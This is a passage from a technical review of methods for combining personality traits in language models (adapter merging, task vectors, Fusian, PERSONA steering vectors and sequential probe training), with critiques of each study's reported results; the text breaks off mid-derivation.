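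Merging also caused losses in Pulici and colleagues' experiment, even though the updates for different articles were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.007. With 16 or more articles, merging preserved only 12 to 16% of the separate adapters' gains in recalling facts without the article in the prompt. One adapter trained on all the articles together preserved 94%. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) compares averaging, stacking and two other ways of merging five article adapters, and finds that their results are within about one percentage point of each other. It concludes that the difficulty lies in combining independently trained adapters, whatever the method. Facts may be harder to merge than traits, because each fact depends on a precise association, whereas a trait affects many words. Averaging 16 adapters also reduces each one to a sixteenth of its trained strength.

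### Personality Vector: adding whole weight differences

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, avoided the problem of LoRA factors. They fine-tuned a model on one trait and subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

φ = θ_trait − θ_base.

Researchers call such a difference a task vector. It has one entry for every weight in the model, so it takes up far more space than an adapter, but any sum of task vectors is exact. Adding αφ to the original weights applies the trait, and a coefficient α of 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model.

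Sun and colleagues made ten of these vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each end of each Big Five trait, with 10,000 training dialogues per vector. They then asked the model the 44 items of a Big Five questionnaire as interview questions, and GPT-4o scored its answers from 1 to 5. These scores correlated with human ratings at 0.92.

When single traits were scaled by coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, each trait's score had a correlation above 0.9 with its coefficient. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Coefficients above 1 made the trait stronger than it was in the fine-tuned model. At 2.0, for example, the low-agreeableness model wrote "you're just a pawn in my game" in its self-introduction. Performance on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, stayed stable across the whole range of coefficients.

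Subtraction worked less well. If a vector contained only its trait, subtracting the high-extraversion vector would lower extraversion and subtracting the low-extraversion vector would raise it. Sun and colleagues conclude that this is what happened, but their scores show a decline in both cases:

| Trait | Original model | High vector subtracted | Low vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
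| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the low vector always left a higher score than subtracting the high one, so the vectors contain some information about direction. But the decline common to both subtractions was larger. It averaged about 1.0, and the choice of vector moved the score only about 0.45 up or down from there. The answers also began to include disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", and a model that denies having feelings will score low on most personality questions, whichever trait they measure.

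Sun and colleagues attribute this to a subspace that all ten vectors share. They found cosines above 0.3 across the set, even between vectors for opposite ends of the same trait. Every vector came from training on personal, emotional dialogue, which taught the model to talk like a person as well as to show the trait. Subtracting any of the vectors removes some of that ability.

The shared part also matters when vectors are added. Suppose five vectors of length 1 all have a cosine of 0.3 with one another because each contains the same component. That component accounts for 30% of each vector's squared length but 68% of the sum's, because its five copies point in the same direction while the trait-specific parts point in different directions. Most of the combined change would then have little to do with any particular trait.

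### Five personality vectors at once

For the multi-trait test, Sun and colleagues combined a high or low vector for each Big Five trait, covering all 32 possible profiles. Within each model, they applied all five vectors with the same coefficient. They varied this coefficient from 0.1 to 0.4 across models, making 128 models. They stopped at 0.4 because AlpacaEval performance fell once the five coefficients added up to more than 2.

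The shared component could explain that limit. Five vectors at 0.4 add as much of that component as one vector at 2.0, the largest single coefficient tested. The overall size of the weight change is a less likely cause. If the cosine similarity between each pair of vectors is 0.3, five vectors at 0.5 produce a smaller total change than the single vector at 2.0, which did no visible harm.

Sun and colleagues also tried two common ways of reducing interference. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each vector, chooses a sign for each weight and merges only the entries with that sign. With their settings, DaRE randomly deletes half of the entries and doubles the rest. The table gives the average correlation between a trait's setting and its score. In the last column, the score is based on word categories in the model's self-introduction instead of the questionnaire.

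| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, questionnaire | Qwen2.5-7B, questionnaire | Llama-3.1-8B, writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with trait adjectives | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Adjusting trait-related neurons | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Plain sum | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Plain sum with DaRE | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| TIES with DaRE | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The plain sum is exact, so the merge method cannot explain why its correlation is 0.58, compared with more than 0.9 for one vector. Prompting produced the same kinds of profile with a correlation of 0.83, so the traits do not exclude each other. High cosine similarities may be part of the reason. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which closely aligned LoRA weights merged poorly.

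However, the drop in correlation from 0.9 to 0.58 probably overstates the interference. The single-trait coefficients went up to 2.0, but the multi-trait ones only went up to 0.4. Over a narrower range, ordinary variation in the scores lowers the correlation more, even if the traits do not affect each other. A fairer test would measure each trait at coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4, with and without the other four vectors.

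The loss also varied by trait. With the plain sum on Llama, the correlation for openness was 0.55, about the same as with prompting, but for neuroticism it was only 0.42, compared with 0.88 for prompting. As with P-React, these figures cover only the trait being set, not side effects on the others. On writing style, the sum with DaRE did about as well as prompting, but none of the correlations was high.

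Sun and colleagues also combined a trait with a character. They trained a model to play historical and fictional figures, then added its weight difference, scaled by 0.6, and a personality vector, scaled by 1.4. Beethoven's extraversion score rose from 2.4 to 3.9. In one answer, the character no longer admitted to being shy and called himself a genius, but he was still recognisably Beethoven.

### Fusian: one trait at a requested intensity

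*Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026) also blends adapters, but all of them are trained for the same trait. Chen and Pan wanted a model to show a trait at a requested intensity, such as 70% extraverted. They used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular personality questionnaire with four pairs of opposites, such as thinking and feeling. They list combining several of these dimensions as future work.

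Chen and Pan trained Qwen3-14B towards one end of a trait pair with a rank-8 LoRA and saved the adapter after every update. They scored each saved adapter from 0 to 100% by having the model answer 50 questionnaire items with it. The scores did not rise steadily. The score for feeling was 61% at step 3, fell to 51% at step 6, reached about 96% by step 38 and did not reach 100% until step 119. They discarded unstable stretches and kept ten adapters with evenly spaced scores.

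A small network then learned to blend these ten adapters. It receives the target intensity and produces a probability distribution over sets of ten positive weights that sum to 1. The system draws one set of weights, blends the adapters and gives the questionnaire to the resulting model. The network gets a higher reward the closer the score is to the target, and a bonus if the score almost matches it.

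On average, Fusian missed the target by 6.8 percentage points, and the correlation between requested and measured intensity was 0.88. Using the single saved adapter nearest to the target gave an error of 10.2 points and a correlation of 0.69. Scaling a personality vector gave an error of 11.4 points and a correlation of 0.62, well below the correlation of more than 0.9 that Sun and colleagues found for single traits. For intuition, another MBTI trait, scaling the vector gave a correlation of −0.15. Scaling a single trait may therefore not work as smoothly with a different model and questionnaire.

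When Chen and Pan also replaced the learned weights with linear interpolation between the two adapters nearest to the target, the average error for feeling doubled from 5.0 to 10.0 points. Even when two adapters came from the same training run and were for the same trait, averaging their weights often did not produce behaviour halfway between them.

These results are limited because Chen and Pan used the same questionnaire items to score the saved adapters, reward the network and test the final system. Fusian may therefore have learned to hit targets on those 50 items more precisely than it can control a conversation. In their one example conversation, with a user upset about a failed presentation, the response does change from analytical advice at 20% feeling to warm reassurance at 80%.

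### Persona Learning from Feedback: exact sums with chosen coefficients

Shen and colleagues trained four adapters, which they call personas, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. Warm and impersonal are opposite ends of a voice axis, and concise and thorough of a depth axis. The adapters share no parameters, and each learned only its own trait.

During training, the model answers a request with one adapter switched on. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, compares the answer with a description of the trait and writes feedback on what to change and what to keep. The original model then receives the description and the feedback in its prompt and computes next-token probabilities at each position in the same answer. Training adjusts the adapter to bring the adapted model's probabilities closer to these. If the feedback includes no changes, training skips the answer.

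When a user wants two traits, such as warm and concise, the system adds all four adapters. On each axis, the coefficients are

wanted trait: ¼ + λ/2,
opposite trait: ¼ − λ/2.

λ sets the strength of each axis. With λ = 1 on both axes, the combination is 0.75 warm − 0.25 impersonal + 0.75 concise − 0.25 thorough. For pairs that include thorough, Shen and colleagues tried λ values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on the voice axis, using 50 validation requests, and chose 0.25. Warm and thorough therefore becomes 0.375 warm + 0.125 impersonal + 0.75 thorough − 0.25 concise. Since 0.25 was the lowest value they tried, a weaker voice might have worked better.

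The advantage of these coefficients is clearest when the adapters share a component, as the personality vectors do. Suppose every adapter is the sum of a shared part s and its own trait, and opposite traits are exact opposites. Adding the warm and concise adapters keeps both traits at full strength but includes s twice. Averaging them leaves one copy of s but halves both traits. In the four-adapter formula, the coefficients always sum to 1, so s appears once, and the net strength of each trait is λ. Subtracting the opposite adapters removes the extra copy of s and restores the strength that averaging would lose.

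Shen and colleagues compared the three rules on 100 validation requests. A judge model, GPT-6-luna, compared each answer with one from the original model, whose prompt included both trait descriptions. Ties count as half a win. The middle columns follow from the simplified assumption above.

| Rule | Copies of the shared part | Strength of each trait | Wins against prompting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
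| Plain sum of two adapters | 2 | 1 | 39% (30–48) |
| Average of two adapters | 1 | 0.5 | 50% (42–59) |
| Four adapters with chosen strengths | 1 | 1, or 0.25 for voice with thorough | 70% (62–78) |

All three rules are exact in the weights, but their results differ by 31 percentage points. The plain sum did worse than a prompt even though it contains both complete adapters. The shared component could explain the order of the results, although Shen and colleagues did not test that explanation. The 70% figure is somewhat optimistic because half of these requests had already been used to choose the voice strength for the thorough pairs.

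On new requests, a judge compared answers from the combined adapters with answers from each adapter alone, and chose the answer that better suited a user who wanted both traits.

| Requested pair | Wins against the voice adapter alone | Wins against the depth adapter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89% | 72% |
| Warm and thorough | 81% | 47% |
| Impersonal and concise | 51% | 53% |
| Impersonal and thorough | 66% | 63% |

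The warm and concise adapters combined best. When asked for five benefits of working from home, the concise adapter gave a bare list and the warm adapter wrote 129 words. The combination kept the list short and added a friendly opening and some informal phrasing.

Combining the warm and thorough adapters worked no better than using the thorough adapter alone, perhaps because the formula leaves warmth at only a quarter of its strength. Combining the impersonal and concise adapters was not clearly better than using either one alone, but interference may have little to do with that. When users asked only for concise answers, half the answers had eight words or fewer, which is too short for small talk or opinions. The concise adapter alone would then already satisfy both requests.

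The judge compared overall fit and did not score warmth and length separately, so these win rates don't measure how much of each trait was kept. A combination could win by gaining a lot of one trait and losing some of the other. The advantage over prompting is also less certain on new requests, where the impersonal and thorough combination won 56% of comparisons against a prompt with both descriptions, with an interval from 44 to 68%.

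With more adapters, setting their strengths by hand soon becomes impractical. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the coefficients from a simulated user's choices between pairs of outputs, using libraries of 16 to 29 adapters, each trained to improve one measure of quality. After 100 choices, the personalised merge won 64% of decided comparisons against equal coefficients in story writing, 77% in image captioning and 92% in summarising radiology reports. But they caution that even if the weights exactly match how much a user values each quality, the merged model may not deliver that balance.

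## PERSONA: adding Big Five steering vectors during a conversation

Shen, Wu and colleagues estimated their coefficients from a user's choices, but in PERSONA the model sets its own coefficients before every reply. Feng and colleagues presented PERSONA in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The coefficients apply to steering vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, extracted with the contrastive method described earlier. Feng and colleagues argue that these vectors are approximately orthogonal and obey ordinary arithmetic. Multiplying a vector by a number sets the trait's intensity, adding vectors combines traits, and subtracting a vector suppresses its trait. Their experiments are the strongest published case for simply adding trait vectors.

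### The ten vectors

The table gives the judge's score, out of 100, when Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each vector alone. The column for 0 gives the unsteered model's scores.

| Trait | Vector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| | Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Conscientiousness | Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
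| | Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Extraversion | Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| | Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| | Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Neuroticism | Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| | Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The unsteered model already scores above 90 for dependable, compassionate and calm, so the vectors for these traits can raise its scores only slightly. Its self-interested score could rise much further, but that vector has little effect, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. The other six vectors work well. The definition of "careless" is broader here than in everyday speech and covers people who are spontaneous, flexible and comfortable improvising.

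Feng and colleagues also gave the steered model their scenario version of the 44-item questionnaire. They conclude that the vectors scale linearly because the correlation between coefficient and score was above 0.9 for most traits. But the correlation can be that high even when the relationship is strongly curved. The nervous scores, for example, rise very unevenly but have a correlation of 0.95.

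### One turn of the loop

PERSONA runs the same steps before each reply:

1. The model reads a description of its character and the latest message, and predicts five coefficients between −2 and 2, one for each Big Five trait. Each is a change from a default personality, which the prompt describes as cooperative, organised and calm, with moderate extraversion and openness.
2. The program sets any coefficient smaller than 0.5 in size to zero.
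3. For each remaining trait, it takes the vector for the high end if the coefficient is positive and for the low end if it is negative, and rescales that vector to length 1.
4. It multiplies each vector by the size of its coefficient and adds up the results.
5. It adds this sum to the residual stream at one layer while the model writes the reply.

In symbols, with u_d for the chosen unit vector of trait d, the steering is

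h ← h + Σ |α_d| u_d,

where the sum runs over the traits with |α_d| ≥ 0.5. The next turn starts again with five new predictions.

One of the test characters is Marcus Johnson, a chef who runs a food truck. A representative of the local food truck association invites him to weekly meetups and joint marketing events while his queue is growing and he hasn't started the next day's preparation. His reply should sound overwhelmed but respectful. Without steering, the model's reply thanks the representative, weighs the benefits and mentions needing to manage time better.

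For the steered reply, the model lowered conscientiousness. The prediction prompt probably encouraged this, because it lists crisis situations as a reason to do so. It also lists crisis management as a reason to lower neuroticism, which is an odd fit for a character who should sound overwhelmed. Feng and colleagues don't give the coefficients, but the model might, for example, have predicted −1.5 for conscientiousness, 0.3 for neuroticism, −0.2 for agreeableness and 0 for the other two. The threshold would then remove the two small values, and the program would multiply the careless vector by 1.5 and add it at the chosen layer. The steered Marcus begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you", complains about the generator and the health inspector, and puts off the decision.

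This reply sounds anxious as well as disorganised, perhaps partly because the vectors overlap. The careless and nervous vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60, so 1.5 units of careless also push the model 0.9 units towards nervous, three times as far as the discarded neuroticism coefficient would have. The overlap helps in this scene, but it would do harm if Marcus were supposed to be disorganised and cheerful.

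A second example does combine several traits. Elena, a public defender, has to turn down a team lunch because of a court deadline. PERSONA's steering vector is

1.0 × dependable − 1.0 × outgoing − 0.5 × compassionate.

The unsteered model's reply includes warm thanks to her colleague and a claim to be swamped. The steered model's reply includes "I'll pass this time" and mentions urgent files for the next day's hearings. Feng and colleagues interpret this as resolving a conflict between agreeableness and conscientiousness, but they do not show what each vector does alone here. The dependable vector barely raised its own trait in the single-vector test, so subtracting the other two vectors may account for most of the change.

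Elena's formula also differs from the loop in the pseudocode, which would add the solitary and self-interested vectors instead of subtracting their opposites. The two are equivalent only if opposite vectors point in exactly opposite directions. The choice could matter for agreeableness, because subtracting the compassionate vector lowered compassion by 19 points, while adding the self-interested vector raised self-interest by only 5.

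### Win rates over the unsteered model

To test the loop, Feng and colleagues wrote 100 characters and gave each a conversation of eight scenes, for a total of 800 replies. GPT-4.1-mini compared every steered reply with an unsteered one from the same model. Both versions received the character description. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the steered reply won.

| Model | Fits the trait and emotion | Depth and relevance | Overall |
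|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 74.3 | 48.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.0 | 61.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7 | 61.4 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9 | 57.2 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.8 | 59.3 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2 | 49.1 | 90.8 |

The judge's prompt labelled the two replies "Steered" and "Non-steered" and always put the steered one first. The overall win rates are probably too high, by an unknown amount, because the judge may have favoured the steered reply for its position or its label. The judge didn't always pick the steered reply, since steered replies from two models won slightly less than half of the comparisons on depth.

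Comparisons between versions of PERSONA are more reliable, because the labels and order stayed the same. On Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate fell from 83.4% to 75.2% when the coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1. The judge's bias can't explain that drop, so the strength of the steering matters. Predicting the coefficients from the whole conversation instead of the current turn lowered the win rate to 80.9%. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 lowered it by only one or two points, not much more than chance variation with 800 comparisons.

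The steered model also analysed the scene in an extra step, so some of the gain could come from that analysis and not from the vectors. A fairer baseline would make the same five predictions and put them in the prompt as words, for example "be much less organised than usual". The character descriptions in this test did not override the vectors, unlike the explicit personality cues in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, perhaps because the descriptions dealt more with jobs and circumstances than with trait levels.

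Feng and colleagues also do not report how often two or more coefficients passed the threshold. If the model usually changed one trait at a time, as it seems to have done for Marcus, then we can learn little from a high win rate about how well the vectors work when added together.

The loop increased Qwen2.5-7B's average time per reply on one A100 graphics processor from 11.24 to 11.86 seconds, or about 5.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most one percentage point in the three models tested. The model's predicted coefficients on MMLU were close to zero, so this is mainly evidence that it avoids steering when steering isn't needed. It does not show that active vectors leave knowledge intact.

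Active vectors changed how often Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. The rate rose from 25.3% to 29.1% with the careless vector and to 29.8% with the inventive one, and fell to 21.1% with the nervous one. Feng and colleagues recommend checking combined vectors before deployment, but these measurements cover only single vectors.

### PersonalityBench scores one trait at a time

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 9.60 with steering and 9.61 with fine-tuning on PersonalityBench, according to the abstract of *PERSONA*. The test comes from *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and has about 90 questions per trait, such as whether to lend a friend money saved for a holiday. A researcher sets the model to one end of a trait, and a judge rates from 1 to 5 how strongly each answer shows that end. The scores for the two ends are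 added, for a maximum of 10.

| Trait | PERSONA vectors | Fine-tuning | Adjusting trait-related neurons | Prompt with a detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 9.81 | 9.66 | 8.50 | 9.21 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.26 | 9.23 | 9.25 | 9.24 |
| Extraversion | 9.45 | 9.86 | 9.86 | 9.46 |
| Agreeableness | 9.69 | 9.87 | 9.64 | 9.68 |
| Neuroticism | 9.79 | 9.42 | 9.92 | 9.54 |
| Average | 9.60 | 9.61 | 9.43 | 9.43 |

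PERSONA and fine-tuning nearly tie on average, but steering was better for some traits, such as neuroticism, and fine-tuning for others, such as extraversion. PERSONA's lead over adjusting neurons comes entirely from openness. On the other four traits, the neuron method averages 9.67 and PERSONA 9.55. PERSONA's scores also varied more between answers than the fine-tuned model's, with a variance of 0.74 against 0.49. The fine-tuning and neuron scores are identical to those Deng and colleagues published in 2024, so Feng and colleagues probably took them from that paper instead of running the methods again.

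Most good methods also score close to the maximum on PersonalityBench. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, call the benchmark "relatively simple" for this reason. Their neuron method scored 9.59 on the same Llama model and 9.89 on Qwen3-8B. A difference of 0.01 near the top of the scale does not show that two methods are equally good in conversation.

The larger problem for composition is that the judge rates only the trait the researcher set. A vector could make the model both outgoing and careless and still get full marks for extraversion. The 9.60 is therefore good evidence only for vectors used one at a time. Deng and colleagues combined traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, only in a few example answers, which they did not score.

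### Adding outgoing and compassionate

Feng and colleagues tested composition directly in three experiments. In the first, they added and subtracted vectors and scored the model on the questionnaire scenarios. Outgoing plus compassionate raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Outgoing minus compassionate kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Outgoing minus solitary raised extraversion more than outgoing alone. Those two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so subtracting solitary is much like using a larger coefficient for outgoing, and the result has little to do with combining traits.

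The second experiment measured the outgoing and compassionate pair more carefully. Feng and colleagues fixed the outgoing coefficient at 1 and varied the compassionate coefficient from −1 to 2, with three runs at each of five neighbouring layers. The table shows the results at layer 20, the best layer, next to the scores for the compassionate vector alone.

| Compassionate coefficient | Agreeableness, compassionate alone | Agreeableness, outgoing also on | Extraversion, outgoing also on |
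|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 85.6 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 86.1 |

Feng and colleagues report that, averaged across the five layers, each unit of compassion changed agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by only 0.6. They conclude that the vectors are causally independent.

This is a weak test because agreeableness was already at 91 out of 100 before any compassion was added. The last step, from 1 to 2, raised it by only about 2 points. The reported average gain of 5.3 matches the two earlier steps alone. With the last step included, the average is 4.2 and the ratio is about seven to one. The small effect on extraversion is still reassuring, but the experiment can't show whether two strong effects persist when combined, because agreeableness could barely rise.

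The first row also shows a sign of interference. When Feng and colleagues subtracted the compassionate vector alone, agreeableness fell by 19.0 points. With the outgoing vector also on, it fell by only 5.7, so the subtraction lost about 70% of its effect. The two tests seem comparable, since their scores at a coefficient of 0 differ by only 0.2. The outgoing vector may also make the text more agreeable, which would be visible only when something else had lowered agreeableness from near its maximum. Feng and colleagues do not discuss this difference. They looked for an effect of compassion on extraversion, but the larger interaction seems to be the outgoing vector's effect on agreeableness.

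### Adding inventive and nervous

In the third experiment, nervousness starts at 13, which avoids the ceiling. Feng and colleagues added the inventive and nervous vectors, each with a coefficient of 1, and also scored carelessness to check for a side effect. The last row of the table is the unsteered score plus the change each vector causes on its own.

| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
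|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Prediction from the separate effects | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |

This is the paper's best result for addition. Both traits kept about 98% of the change they had alone, and the prediction is within 0.6 points for every trait. The side effect on carelessness exactly equals the sum of the two separate side effects. Some of that precision is luck, since repeated runs in the previous experiment had margins of error of about one point.

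This result also differs sharply from the poor results that Ghasemi and colleagues got from plain sums in the same model. The findings do not contradict each other, because Ghasemi and colleagues used a different set-up and other traits, including deception and humour. Feng and colleagues did not report coherence scores for their sums, which makes the two studies harder to compare.

This pair was an easy test, however, because Feng and colleagues chose the inventive vector for its low correlation with both nervous and careless. The inventive vector added only 0.7 points to carelessness, so almost all of the side effect came from the nervous vector. The exact sum for carelessness therefore shows mainly that adding an unrelated vector did not change the nervous vector's effect. A harder test would add two vectors that both raise carelessness, or use a coefficient of 2, where the nervous vector's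 effect grows much faster.

### How orthogonal the vectors are

Some of the other vectors are far from orthogonal. The table lists the large cosines that Feng and colleagues discuss between vectors for different traits. The last column shows how strongly a plain sum of the vectors pushes each trait, as in the honesty and tact example.

| Pair | Cosine | Push on each trait |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 | 1.75 |
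| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 | 0.29 |

This set is hard to call approximately orthogonal. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), which also found that Big Five vectors were not independent, treats a cosine above 0.5 as strong overlap. The method's name has also caused some confusion. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes PERSONA as using orthogonalised vectors, but the loop changes only their lengths, not the angles between them.

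Calm and careless would be a revealing pair to test because their vectors largely cancel, even though a relaxed person who likes to improvise could easily have both traits under PERSONA's broad definition of careless. Restoring the full push would take a coefficient of about 3.5 on each vector, but the loop allows no more than 2. The prediction prompt also doesn't include the cosines between the vectors, so the model can't account for them when choosing coefficients.

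Feng and colleagues reply that these correlations come from associations in the training text and do not undermine the arithmetic, because the side effects are small and predictable. Their main evidence is the nervous vector's effect on carelessness. Raising its coefficient from 0 to 2 increased nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. At a coefficient of 1, the ratio was 24%, slightly above the 20% limit they give for side effects.

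Even 24% is much less than the cosine suggests. If the two vectors have similar lengths, two units of nervous push the model further along the careless direction than one unit of careless does. But one unit of careless raised the carelessness score to 83.8, while two units of nervous raised it only to 18.2. So the part the two vectors share can't be what makes the model careless, at least not by itself. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that a large cosine is a reason to test a pair but doesn't prove that the pair will fail.

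Even when the effects of steering vectors add up predictably, a large effect from one vector can spoil the combination. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report that subtracting a sycophancy vector lowered a model's warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector as well raised it only to 30.0, about half the original score. Warmth steering alone had raised the score by 4.5 points, so adding the separate effects predicts 31.0, close to the measured result.

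PERSONA's experiments cover so few combinations that it is uncertain how far the result extends. Ten vectors make 40 pairs from different traits, and Feng and colleagues report composition scores for two of them. The loop can also switch on three, four or five traits at once, which gives another 192 combinations of high and low ends. If the effects add, ten single-vector tests at each strength would be enough to predict all of these. But the effects may not add. In other Big Five experiments, reported in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) found cross-trait effects that persisted even after they made the vectors exactly orthogonal.

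## Sequential Adaptive Steering: training each vector with the earlier ones switched on

Bhandari and colleagues' result suggests that the angle between two vectors is only part of the problem. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*. Their vectors act at different layers, so the first vector has already changed the activations that reach the second vector's layer. Their method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, therefore trains the second vector with the first switched on.

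### How an earlier vector changes the activations

Suppose an extraversion vector acts at layer 12 and a neuroticism vector at layer 20. The simplest approach is to train both on an unsteered model's activations. But when a user turns up extraversion, the activations at layer 20 may be unlike those used to train the neuroticism vector, whose direction may no longer separate anxious text from calm text. Hoppe and colleagues argue that the second vector can then lose its effect or make the text incoherent.

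The same concern arises when steering a single concept at many layers. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) fitted the interventions one layer at a time, with those at earlier layers switched on. This worked better than fitting every layer from the unsteered model. *LinEAS* (2025) instead trains the interventions at all layers jointly.

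Hoppe and colleagues cite *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* for the claim that separately trained trait vectors collapse when combined. However, that study steered one trait at a time, and its trait directions were nearly orthogonal. Its model produced gibberish at coefficients above 0.4, but this happened with a single trait's vectors added across all layers. PERSONA is a counterexample to any general claim of collapse, since its inventive and nervous vectors combined almost without loss. But both vectors were added at the same layer, so no layers in between could transform one before the other was added.

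### Probes, layers and the training sequence

Hoppe and colleagues used about 10,000 texts per Big Five trait, half showing the high end and half the low end. They recorded the model's activations on these texts and trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. Their probe is a logistic regression. For an activation vector h, it gives the probability of the high end as

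p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where training sets the vector w and the number b. The steering vector is w rescaled to length 1. Most of the earlier experiments used a difference between average activations instead.

To choose each trait's layer, they used the Fisher ratio, which measures how well a layer separates the two groups. One projects the activations onto a line, which gives each text a single number, and computes

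Fisher ratio = (μ_high − μ_low)² / (σ²_high + σ²_low),

where μ is a group's mean and σ² its variance. Suppose that the means at layer 12 are 3 and 1 and both variances are 1. The ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the means at layer 20 are 8 and 2 but both variances are 9, the ratio is 36/18, also 2. The gap is three times as large, but so is the spread. Hoppe and colleagues computed the ratio on short generated sentences, searched only the middle layers and took the layer with the highest value. Their appendix instead describes choosing the layer by the probe's accuracy on held-out texts, so the exact rule is uncertain.

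The first probe trains on ordinary activations. The second trains on activations from both unsteered runs and runs with the first vector added at random strengths. The third probe's training set includes activations shifted by both earlier vectors, and so on. The unsteered examples matter because a user may leave the earlier traits at zero. During generation, each vector is added at its own layer for every token.

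### Why random shifts act as a penalty

Let u be the earlier vector, and assume for now that both vectors act at the same layer. A random shift replaces h with h + au, where a is a random number with mean 0 and variance s², drawn without regard to the text's label. The probe's input to the logistic function, z = w·h + b, becomes

z + a(w·u).

The shift therefore disturbs the probe only to the extent that w overlaps with u. For an example with label y (1 for high, 0 for low), the training loss is

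log(1 + e^z) − yz.

Averaged over the random shifts, the second part does not change, because a is zero on average. The first part is curved, so equal shifts up and down do not cancel. A second-order Taylor expansion adds half its curvature, which is p(1 − p), times the variance of the disturbance, s²(w·u)². Over all the examples, the average loss is approximately

original loss + ½ s² (w·u)² Σ p_i(1 − p_i).

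The extra term penalizes overlap between the new probe and the earlier vector. It pushes w·u towards zero, more strongly when the random shifts are larger. If the shifts do not average to zero, b can absorb their mean, and s² is their variance around that mean.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derived the general form of this penalty for logistic regression. Its noise affects every input, whereas here the noise lies along one direction. The approximation is less accurate for large shifts, but the exact penalty is never negative. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) had already linked noise and penalties in neural networks.

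A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the effect. The extraversion vector points along the first axis. Activations for texts high in neuroticism centre on (0.6, 0.8), and those for texts low in it centre on (−0.6, −0.8). Both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, so the best probe for unsteered activations points along (0.6, 0.8). Adding random, normally distributed shifts with a variance of 3 along the extraversion axis raises the variance there to 4. The best probe divides each coordinate of the group difference by its variance, so it now points along (0.15, 0.8).

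| Neuroticism probe | Cosine with extraversion | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with random extraversion shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without shifts | 0.60 | 84% | 76% |
| Trained with shifts | 0.18 | 82% | 80% |

Retraining makes the probe slightly less accurate on ordinary activations but also less sensitive to extraversion. Steering with the retrained probe also affects extraversion less, since adding one unit of it moves the model 0.18 units along the extraversion direction, compared with 0.60 before.

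### The layers between two probes

In practice the vectors act at different layers, so the second probe has to become insensitive to whatever the first vector has turned into by then. For a small shift a at the earlier layer, the change at the later layer is approximately

aJ(h)u,

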